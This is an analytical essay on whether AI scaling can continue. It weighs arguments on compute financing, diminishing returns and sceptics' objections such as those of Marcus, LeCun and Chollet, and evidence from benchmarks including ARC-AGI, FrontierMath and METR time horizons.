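Laboratories don't have to pay for all this from their profits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic's suppliers and landlords raised nearly $50 billion of debt for a programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion lacks this protection, is repaid last and pays 8.5%.

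Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, especially since Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. But the deal shows that lenders wanted an established company to back 87% of the money. Broadcom and Google can't keep guaranteeing larger sums forever, and a collapse in demand for AI would hurt them at the same time as Anthropic.

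The Information describes capital as the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that one gigawatt of data center capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and puts the investment needed by 2030 at nearly $7 trillion. The two accounts are consistent if they cover different periods. Lenders have so far provided tens of billions of dollars to a single company, which is weak evidence that they will provide trillions.

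### Ord's scaling paradox

Even if the money exists, the returns may not justify spending it. Ord makes this case in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by Forethought. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Both were clear improvements, but in most fields people would expect more from 70 times the resources. Progress has been fast because spending rose so fast, and Ord describes the scaling laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

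He argues that better algorithms don't change this. They lower the compute needed for a given result, but each further improvement still requires the same multiple of the compute used for the last one. In computer science, needing exponentially more resources for steady gains is usually a sign of a brute-force method.

Part of the paradox depends on the choice of measure. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so doubling accuracy takes the same millionfold increase in compute as halving the loss. Progress seems to take much less compute, though still a lot, if we measure how far the loss is above the irreducible loss.

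Ord also gives the best explanation of why companies invested anyway. In 2020 models were so cheap that a company could multiply its spending by thousands and still afford it. The table of budgets shows that this room for growth is running out. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord is generally neutral on whether the scaling laws will hold. He expects scaling to contribute perhaps half as much to progress as it has since 2020, with appreciable slowing from 2027. He allows that a new way of using compute could take over, as reinforcement learning did.

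### Hooker's small models

Sara Hooker, who led research at Cohere and now runs Adaption Labs, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast, because small models now often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, for example, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. According to Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, she finds that this trend is systematic across two years of entries to a public leaderboard.

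These comparisons are good evidence that parameter count is a poor guide to ability, but weaker evidence about compute. Falcon has over 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the usual formula, Falcon used only about five times the compute. The small models are also newer, and a developer who used the same data and methods to train a large model would expect it to beat the small one.

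In the Indian Express interview *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans*, Hooker says that "just making the model bigger is done". She accepts that pretraining may still bring some gains, but doubts that anyone will quadruple the size of their model in a year, as developers used to. She sees more promise in reinforcement learning and inference compute, which she thinks are much cheaper for the gains they bring. Her company sells an alternative to ever larger models, so her view calls for some caution. Even if she is right about model size, compute could keep growing, since developers can spend it on more text, reinforcement learning or longer answers.

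### What a small gain is worth

Altman accepts the premise of Ord's argument but rejects its conclusion. In a 2025 post, he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If both claims are true, a step that costs ten times as much as the last is worth more than ten times as much, so companies should keep investing.

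Altman gives no unit for intelligence, so neither claim is a measurement. But value can jump when quality rises only a little. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives the example of a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem a $100 query can't. The expensive query may be only slightly better on average, but almost all the value comes from solving the problem.

OpenAI has published graphs in which its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. It presents this as a cycle in which compute leads to better models, which bring in revenue. Ord doubts that compute caused the revenue so directly. He thinks it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford, and he doesn't believe that ten times the compute in one year would have brought in ten times the revenue. He is right that the graphs don't establish which caused which. Anthropic's revenue,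 which grew more than fivefold in the five months to May 2026, is better evidence that improvements can pay off, though it doesn't show that the next, far more expensive improvement will.

### A slowdown is not a ceiling

The table shows how fast intelligence would rise if Altman's logarithm is right and compute growth slows, compared with its rise under fivefold growth. The last column also assumes that algorithms keep cutting the compute needed by two-thirds each year.

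| Annual growth in compute | Rate of progress, compute alone | Rate of progress, with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 times, like recent additions to world capacity | 57% | 74% |
| 1.5 times, from cheaper chips alone | 25% | 55% |

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore reduces progress by less than half. The last column may be too optimistic, because researchers use large amounts of compute to test new algorithms, so slower compute growth could also slow their work. In You's view, there is likewise no reason to expect a "wall" if compute growth slows around 2029, since the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat.

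How much a slowdown matters depends on how much more compute human-level ability requires. If it requires 100 times today's compute, growth of 2.5 times a year would take five years to reach that level, compared with three years without a slowdown. If it requires a million times, the same growth would take 15 years instead of nine, and growth from cheaper chips alone would take about 35. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so matching the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years.

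A shortage of data could be closer to a hard limit. If developers used up the useful text and found no substitute, the part of a model's error that comes from limited data would stop shrinking, however much compute they bought. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could still improve their models.

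## Why do sceptics expect learned systems to level off?

Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and several other well-known researchers think today's learned systems would fall short of human ability even if developers had all the chips, text and money they wanted. Most of these sceptics expect a different method to succeed. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, while LeCun and Ilya Sutskever have each founded a company to look for a better method. A much smaller group argues, mainly from mathematical proofs, that learning from data can't produce human-like ability in any realistic amount of time, or that no model can exceed a certain level on some tasks.

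### Rules and examples

Marcus's objection goes back to experiments he published in 1998. He trained small networks to copy a number written in binary, so an input of 0110 should give 0110, but he showed them only even numbers. A person who sees a few such pairs assumes that 0111 gives 0111. The networks tended to answer 0110. Every even number in binary ends in 0, and training changes a connection in proportion to the signal passing through it. The connections from the last digit carried no signal, so they never changed, and the networks learned to always give 0 as the last digit.

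Marcus concluded that the networks had learned associations between particular digits, while a person learns a rule about a variable, namely that the output always equals the input. He thinks language models have the same weakness on a much larger scale, doing well near their training examples and failing unpredictably further away. More data extends the range of cases they can handle, but unusual cases keep arising. He made this argument against scaling in a 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and repeated in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* (2025) that models given more data would still have trouble with reasoning, factuality, outliers and generalisation.

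Some of the best evidence for the sceptics comes from Go. Researchers trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a program far stronger than any person. Its games showed that KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring, and in 2023 an amateur exploited this weakness to win 14 games out of 15. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cites such defeats in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. He blames feedforward circuits, in which signals pass once through a fixed series of layers. A short program can decide whether two stones belong to the same group by following the chain from stone to stone, however long it is. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can only approximate that rule for the shapes it was trained on, so it needs enormous amounts of data and still misjudges some groups.

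Russell's point is weaker against a model that reasons at length. Each token the model writes goes back through its layers as input, so it can follow a chain of reasoning one step at a time. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that this greatly widens the range of problems a transformer can solve in principle, though training may still fail to find the solution.

Work by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni is also a direct reply to Marcus. In 2018 they found that networks which had learned "walk twice" and "jump" almost always failed at "jump twice". In 2023 they trained an ordinary transformer on thousands of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing, and it then combined new words about as well as people did. The earlier failure therefore came at least partly from the training, though the new network still struggled with kinds of combination it hadn't practised.

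Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) make a newer version of Marcus's argument in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*. They accept that language models can reason deeply, but only in mathematics and coding, because those fields already have rigorous abstractions such as formal logic and programming languages. They propose building similar structures for other fields, such as a graph of medical facts and the relations between them, and using these to generate exercises for small specialist models. A general model would then pass each part of a question to the right specialist.

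Belova and colleagues may be right, but mathematics and coding are also the fields where a program can check the answer, which makes reinforcement learning easy. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model a good graph of a field's concepts but no way to check its answers. If Belova and colleagues are right, the model's reasoning should still improve a lot.

Marcus thinks the argument is already over. He cites speakers at NeurIPS 2025 who had come to agree with him, a programmer's disillusionment with AI coding tools, and a study in which 95% of companies saw little return from generative AI. None of this tests whether networks can learn rules, and a company can fail to make money from a capable model. He also concedes that scaling may be better than any available alternative.

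Marcus's proposal for hybrid systems has done well. AlphaGeometry combined a language model with a logic program, and chatbots now routinely write and run code. When a chatbot multiplies two long numbers this way, the program it runs handles the symbols reliably. Marcus can count this as the hybrid he asked for, though a believer in scaling can see it as a model using a tool. They still disagree about whether the model will choose the right program for an unfamiliar problem.

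### Text and the physical world

LeCun objects to the data that language models learn from. In talks he has compared a language model with a four-year-old child, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. He estimates that the child's optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, or about 1.2 × 10^14 bytes in total (16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million). A model trained on 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each has processed 9 × 10^13 bytes, nearly as much. The child has learned how objects fall, break and hide one another, which people rarely write down.

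The obvious reply is that most of the child's data is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next. Children born blind also grow up with ordinary intelligence, so the number of bytes can't be what matters. But blind children still move about and handle objects. This fits a different version of the argument, in which understanding comes from acting.

A report on the future of AI from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) argues that a robot can test what causes what, while a system that passively takes in text or video typically learns correlations. For example, someone who only watches may learn that umbrellas and wet streets go together, but if they could open an umbrella on a dry day, they would find that the street stays dry. The report calls embodiment a sufficient but not strictly necessary basis for causal learning, and sees no intrinsic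 obstacle so far to robots of human-level ability.

According to Transformer, LeCun is betting on a world model, a system that learns to predict the consequences of actions in a compressed, abstract form. He is also betting on an agent that uses those predictions to try out a move before making it. Meta's V-JEPA 2, an early version, let a robot move objects it had never seen before on command. Meta trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on only about 62 hours of robot recordings, so the result is encouraging evidence about learning from little experience. So far, such planning works only for fairly short and specific tasks. LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, hopes to extend it to abstract goals such as launching a product in a new market.

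None of this shows that language models can't reach human-level ability first. Developers already train them on images and video as well as text, and Morris and colleagues' scale of general intelligence leaves out physical tasks. By that scale, LeCun's objection succeeds only if a poor grasp of the physical world also limits reasoning on non-physical tasks.

### When mistakes add up

LeCun's second argument is that errors accumulate as answers get longer. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a 1% chance of introducing an error the model can't recover from, a 100-token answer has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of avoiding such an error. For 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 0.004%. A model would therefore almost always fail at long answers and long tasks unless its error rate was almost zero.

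The calculation is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, that each one makes the whole task fail and that nobody can correct them. The table keeps the average error rate at 1% per step and changes the other assumptions.

| What the errors are like | Calculation | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, fatal and impossible to correct | 0.99^100 | 37% |
| All on one task in ten, where 10% of steps fail | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9^100 | 90% |
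| The model catches and repairs nine out of ten | 0.999^100 | 90% |
| Three independent attempts at each step, with a majority vote | 0.9997^100 | 97% |

Clustered errors help because they leave most tasks untouched. They ruin the vote, however, if all three attempts make the same mistake.

In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested the voting approach on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They had fresh copies of a small language model vote on each move, and accepted an answer once it was far enough ahead. The system completed the puzzle without an error. This shows that a model that makes mistakes can complete very long tasks, but the researchers had supplied the strategy and divided the work into tiny steps, and few real tasks come already divided like that.

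Majumdar works out more carefully when errors add up. If an answer must match exactly, one wrong token ruins it. If only the meaning has to be right, a synonym does no harm, and the answer fails only when the model makes a choice it can't recover from. How far an error spreads also depends on the kind of writing. In code, a token depends mostly on its neighbours, so a mistake tends to stay local and a checker can find it quickly. In a poem, an early word can affect the rhyme, tone and imagery of everything after it, and no checker can judge it until the poem is finished. The evidence for this contrast is thin, because Majumdar measured the dependencies over only 32 tokens.

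His formal result also assumes that later tokens can't undo an earlier error. That's reasonable for a finished document, but reasoning models often write down a mistake, notice it and start again before giving an answer. For these models, the result applies to the final answer but applies little to the reasoning that led to it. LeCun's argument still has some force, because correcting errors doesn't remove the exponential decline. A model that repairs nine errors in ten can do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, but that chance still falls exponentially as tasks get longer. Developers therefore have to keep lowering the rate of uncaught errors for models to do longer tasks.

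### Being skilled and learning quickly

François Chollet, a former Google researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the field was wrong to measure intelligence by skill at particular tasks, because a developer can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had.

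AlphaZero, for example, played about 44 million training games of chess, many thousands of times more than a grandmaster plays in a lifetime. If somebody changed the way a knight moves, the grandmaster would adapt within an afternoon, while AlphaZero would have to train again. The grandmaster is therefore more intelligent by Chollet's definition, even though AlphaZero would win every match. Scaling could keep producing systems that are very good at what their developers prepared them for but poor at anything new.

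To measure the difference, Chollet designed ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. People find most of them easy, but language models did very badly on them for five years.

The best reply is that models can acquire the ability to learn. GPT-3 could already learn simple tasks from examples in its prompt, and in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on ARC. Chollet called this a genuine advance in adapting to new tasks, but he did not change his view of pretraining. He said that training a bigger GPT-4 on more data could not have produced the result, because it depended on searching for a solution at inference. OpenAI had also trained o3 on ARC's public puzzles, the kind of preparation he had warned about. He has since released harder versions of ARC with new kinds of puzzle.

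His definition is a good guide to how well a system will handle unexpected situations, but it's less useful for predicting which jobs the system can do. A company that wants its invoices processed has no reason to care how much training the model needed.

### Learning from experience

Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, which believers in scaling often quote, but he thinks language models are a poor example of its lesson. In interviews in 2025, he argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say, whereas animals learn to predict what will happen. Animals act, see the results and adjust throughout their lives.

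Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed with Andrew Barto in the 1980s, updates a prediction before the final outcome is known. Suppose a driver expects a 30-minute journey home. After 10 minutes she meets a traffic jam and expects another 35. She can raise her estimate for the whole journey to 45 minutes without waiting to arrive. Transformer notes that researchers later found the same algorithm at work in the brain's dopamine system. In the reinforcement-learning loop that Khatri and colleagues used, by contrast, a model may write 12,000 tokens and get a single reward at the end, which the algorithm credits equally to every token.

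Sutskever also thinks something is missing. In a November 2025 interview he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes the best in the field with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first, but even more extreme. This would explain how a model can score very well on programming tests and yet, when a user asks it to fix a bug, reintroduce one it fixed a minute earlier.

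#### How much practice a model needs

People learn language from far less text than models do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many.

A common answer is that evolution did most of the child's training in advance. That may be true of sight and movement, but Sutskever points out that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that people have a better way of learning. This is plausible, though evolution may have prepared people for something more general that programming uses, such as handling abstract symbols.

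A stronger answer is that the inefficiency may not matter, because a developer pays for training once and can then run millions of copies. A model that needs 100,000 times as much text as a person can still be cheap per user, provided the text exists. Poor sample efficiency therefore hurts most where examples are scarce, as with a rare disease, a new scientific field or the habits of one office.

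#### Learning after release

A new employee is often not much use in the first week but very useful after a year. A language model doesn't improve like this, because developers stop changing its parameters before they release it. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, AAAI's panel also identified continual learning (the ability to go on learning while in use) as a gap, along with long-term planning and memory for particular events.

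Developers can't fix this just by continuing to train the model, because a network that learns a new task tends to overwrite what it knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In Majumdar's theory, training on one task reassigns part of the network's limited capacity, and performance drops most on the tasks that share the least structure with the new one. A model trained for a month on a law firm's procedures might get worse at chemistry.

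The usual substitute is to let the model keep notes, or to put everything relevant in its prompt. This works well for facts, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that it can't replace real learning, because imitating people can't teach a system to keep building new knowledge for years. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, debated his argument in 2026. One objected that reinforcement learning isn't imitation, so the argument may not cover current models. Another thought the obstacle was commercial, because a company whose copy of a model had learned on the job would have to start again whenever the developer released a better model, which now happens every few months.

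Blog comments carry little authority, but the commercial point is sensible. It suggests that the lack of continual learning is weak evidence that it's impossible. One reader also pointed out that continual learning depends on sample efficiency. If a person needs 5 or 10 demonstrations of a task, a system that learns 100 times more slowly needs 500 to 1,000, and no manager would give that many. Frequent retraining can replace continual learning for knowledge that many users share, but it helps much less with knowledge specific to one workplace.

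### Proofs that it can't be done

Sceptics who expect a permanent limit need an argument that covers methods nobody has invented yet, and a flattening curve doesn't provide one. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, fits an S-shaped curve to scores on one exam and treats 90% as a stand-in for AGI. But any exam score has to flatten as it nears 100%, however capable the models are.

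The most ambitious proof comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer with ideal learning methods who can collect as many examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves in a human-like way more often than chance. If 5 of 100 possible responses to a situation count as human-like, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time. Her program must beat chance by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations become more complex.

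Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable. If a conjecture closely related to P ≠ NP is true, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every case of the problem in a time that grows at a manageable rate. The obstacle is exponential growth, since 60 yes-or-no features can describe more than 10^18 different situations and each extra feature doubles that number. They conclude that any AI system built in the near future can only be a decoy, which looks like human cognition but isn't.

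Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied later in 2024 that the proof lets the examples follow any pattern. Some patterns are impossible to learn efficiently, such as responses that encode the solutions to very hard puzzles. The proof shows that such patterns exist, but not that human behaviour is one of them. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that such behaviour is hard to learn. They would also have to account for the biases of a particular learning system, which make some patterns much easier for it to learn than others.

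Guerzhoy's reply succeeds. Worst-case proofs are often a poor guide to practice. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training a network of three units is intractable in the worst case, but engineers now train networks with millions of units. Language models also predict what people write far better than chance. The theorem Guerzhoy is answering is about how difficulty grows with size, so one success at one size can't refute it, but it is a good reason to doubt that human language is among the impossible cases.

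Majumdar's 2026 theorem is more modest and harder to dispute. He defines the reliability ceiling of a task as:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the input, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty the input removes. Suppose eight answers are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 3 bits. If the input narrows them down to two, 1 bit remains. The input has removed 2 of the 3 bits, so R* is about 0.67. No model, whatever its size or design, can extract more information about the answer than the input contains.

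The main assumption is that the model sees only the input. Extra information raises the ceiling, just as it lowers the floor in Majumdar's account of loss, but how far depends on the task. In arithmetic and formal proofs, there is no gap between the ceiling and a perfect score. In medical diagnosis, further tests can in principle close the gap. In creative writing, part of the gap is permanent because readers want different things. He finds some support in test results, since the best scores on most writing benchmarks have stalled well below the maximum, while the mathematics scores that have stalled are nearly perfect.

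However, R* isn't an accuracy. In the example it is 0.67, but the best possible guesser would be right only half the time. More importantly, the same ceiling applies to people. A doctor with the same notes lacks the same information, and no novelist can please every reader. The theorem gives good reason not to expect scale to produce perfection, but it doesn't set a ceiling for models that is below human level.

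### What three quarters of researchers said

Sceptics often cite a survey that AAAI published in March 2025. Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up" current AI approaches would produce AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents, of whom about 20% were students and just over half were in North America. Academia was the main affiliation for 67%, and 19% worked in corporate research, so people who build the largest models were probably a small minority. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Reasoning(55%, or about 260 people) and robots (31%, or about 150) were both optional, so the 76% very likely rests on fewer than 475 answers. Even with only 150 answers, the margin of sampling error would be about 7 percentage points either way, which would still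 leave a clear majority. The bigger uncertainty is whether the people who chose to answer think like other researchers.

Press reports also narrowed the question. Live Science reported it as a question about large language models, and Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's view of them. The phrase "current approaches" is broader, and respondents might or might not have taken it to include reinforcement learning or models that use tools. AAAI's project ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models were new.

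In the same survey, about 62% of those who answered on reasoning thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons like a person, which is close to Marcus's position. But the scaling question didn't cover when AGI would arrive or how hard the missing piece would be to find. Both someone who thought AGI was impossible and someone who expected the one missing discovery within two years could have answered "very unlikely".

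### How long would a new method take?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander grants for the sake of argument that language models will never reach AGI and asks how much this would delay AGI. He reads LeCun as wanting something as new as the transformer was in 2017, and Marcus as wanting to go back further and add something to deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010.

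To estimate the wait he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. His figures match a simple formula for the probability that the wait is longer than x years:

P(wait > x) = t / (t + x)

| Chance that the advance has arrived | As big as the transformer (t = 9) | As big as deep learning (t = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5 years |
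| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasises the first row. He argues that even someone who agrees with LeCun or Marcus should assign a 25% chance to a suitable breakthrough within three to five years, which is about when many believers in language models expect AGI. He thinks the wait will probably be shorter, because there are many more researchers now and AI systems will increasingly help them.

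The last row, calculated with the same formula, gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 or 48 years. The calculation also covers any advance of a certain size, while AGI may need a particular one, or several. In 2017 nobody could have said which of the missing pieces the transformer would provide. So Alexander has a good case that a sceptic about language models can't rule out AGI soon, but a much weaker case that needing a new method would add little delay.

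He adds that developers wouldn't have to start from nothing. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer, and he thinks most of that time went into scaling up. Anyone who finds a better method in 2030 will have enormous data centres ready to run it. Laboratories have little reason to risk a new method while the old one still improves with scale. If the old method stops improving, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the ideas they already have, followed by progress at the old rate.

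The history of neural networks partly supports him. Backpropagation was well known by the late 1980s, but researchers lacked enough data and fast enough chips for it until 2012. Developers now have both. Reasoning models support him even more, since OpenAI introduced them when companies were reportedly getting disappointing returns from larger pretraining runs. But these models used the same networks, chips and text as earlier ones. If LeCun and Sutton are right that a system has to learn by acting, developers will also need robots and long-running tasks to train it on, and they have far fewer of those than chips.

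## How close are systems to human ability, and whose forecasts held?

By late 2026, leading models could solve research-level mathematics problems that would take a specialist weeks. But on the everyday tasks that OpenAI's staff gave them, they succeeded 80% of the time only when the task would take a person about 15 minutes or less. Most of the disagreement about how close these systems are to human ability is over which kind of result to trust.

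### Puzzles and research mathematics

ARC-AGI-2, Chollet's second set of coloured-grid puzzles, came out in March 2025. In the organisers' trials, the average person solved about 60% of the puzzles, while leading models scored in single digits. Within a year, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85%. That is above the average person's score but below what a small group could do, since at least two people had solved each puzzle.

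ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that have no instructions, so a player has to discover the goal and the rules by acting. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that shows the model the game and manages its record of earlier moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, got the lower score with the standard harness it uses for every company's models. The higher score came from a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed.

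The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models. The other number is more relevant to a customer buying a finished product. Developers had had six months to prepare their models for games of this kind, so neither number is a clean measure of how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar, which is what Chollet wanted to know.

In mathematics, the best AI score on Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark, was about 5% in July 2025. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, later found errors in many FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of those and then the remaining one, which no AI had solved before. There is no human score for Tier 4. In a 2025 contest on easier FrontierMath problems, teams of about five mathematicians and students solved 19% on average in four and a half hours, though they would have done much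 better with more time and the right specialists. FrontierMath may also overstate mathematical ability, because it scores only the final answer, which a computer checks, and a model can sometimes reach that answer by guessing a pattern without proving anything.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

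1. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length.
2. A model with suitable tools attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The curve has this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

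P(t) is a system's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. People have no score on this measure because the times from their successful attempts are used to set t.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the 50% horizon as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

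A 50% chance of success is a low standard for most jobs. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply that b is about 0.58, which would put the horizon for 95% success at about 2 minutes. That last figure is only an illustration, and METR doesn't publish horizons for very high reliability because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. Still, it supports Marcus's complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart of 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems.

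The estimates for the best models are also very uncertain. METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein, one of its researchers, called the measurement "extremely noisy". In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, but that outside that range difficulty rises roughly as METR assumed. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls between 2 and 30 minutes,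 so the chart probably exaggerates progress in those years compared with progress since.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reject the scale altogether. In *The latest AI scaling graph* they argue that it makes no sense to give songwriting a length, because Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for five years. They are right that length alone doesn't determine difficulty. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. But Fithian's curve shows that longer software tasks are harder for models on the whole, at least above half an hour. The horizon is therefore reasonable as an average for software, though it doesn't reliably predict whether a model will complete a particular task.

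### A scale without people on it

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. No point on the scale represents human performance, so the index measures how fast models are improving, not how close they are to human ability.

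Forecasters therefore convert ECI scores into task lengths. Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points have corresponded to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At that rate, the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and Astra would mean that Astra can complete tasks about ten times as long (2^3.4). This conversion assumes that the relationship still holds for models beyond the range of METR's tasks, and it has the same bias as the benchmarks towards work that a program can mark.

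### What happens on the job

Naam compared these projections with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the horizon on real tasks was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the one the company reported because Naam adjusted it for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Converting ECI scores into METR horizons gives roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

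Much of that gap may come from how task length is measured. METR's contractors start each task knowing nothing about the project, and METR estimates that an expert who knew it could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google measured tasks by the time such an expert would need, correcting for a tenfold difference still leaves the projections three or four times too long.

A fixed difference between newcomers and experts wouldn't explain Naam's evidence about growth, which is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. One possible cause is that employees hand over messier work as the models improve, which would hold the success rate down. Even so, Naam has the better evidence about what the models could do for those companies in 2026.

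Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's first study, published in March 2025, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which were the ones most like real work. Those models are now old. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* presented METR's newest results, from a suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that judgment lags behind coding.

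In one of the new tasks, models had to design an evaluation of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR now rates the design work of models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so judgment is improving too. Nobody can say how fast, because experts have to mark each answer and often disagree.

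METR also tested whether agents could improve on people's work in the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. This is a fairer test of research ability than a benchmark with an answer key, because nobody knew in advance what the next improvement would be. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 in 82 steps. METR estimated, very roughly, that a further 1% gain took a person 16 hours, or about $2,500 of work. It gave six models up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and two older models made no real gain. The best agent was at least as good value as a person up to about $3,300, beyond which a person was cheaper. Newer models might do better.

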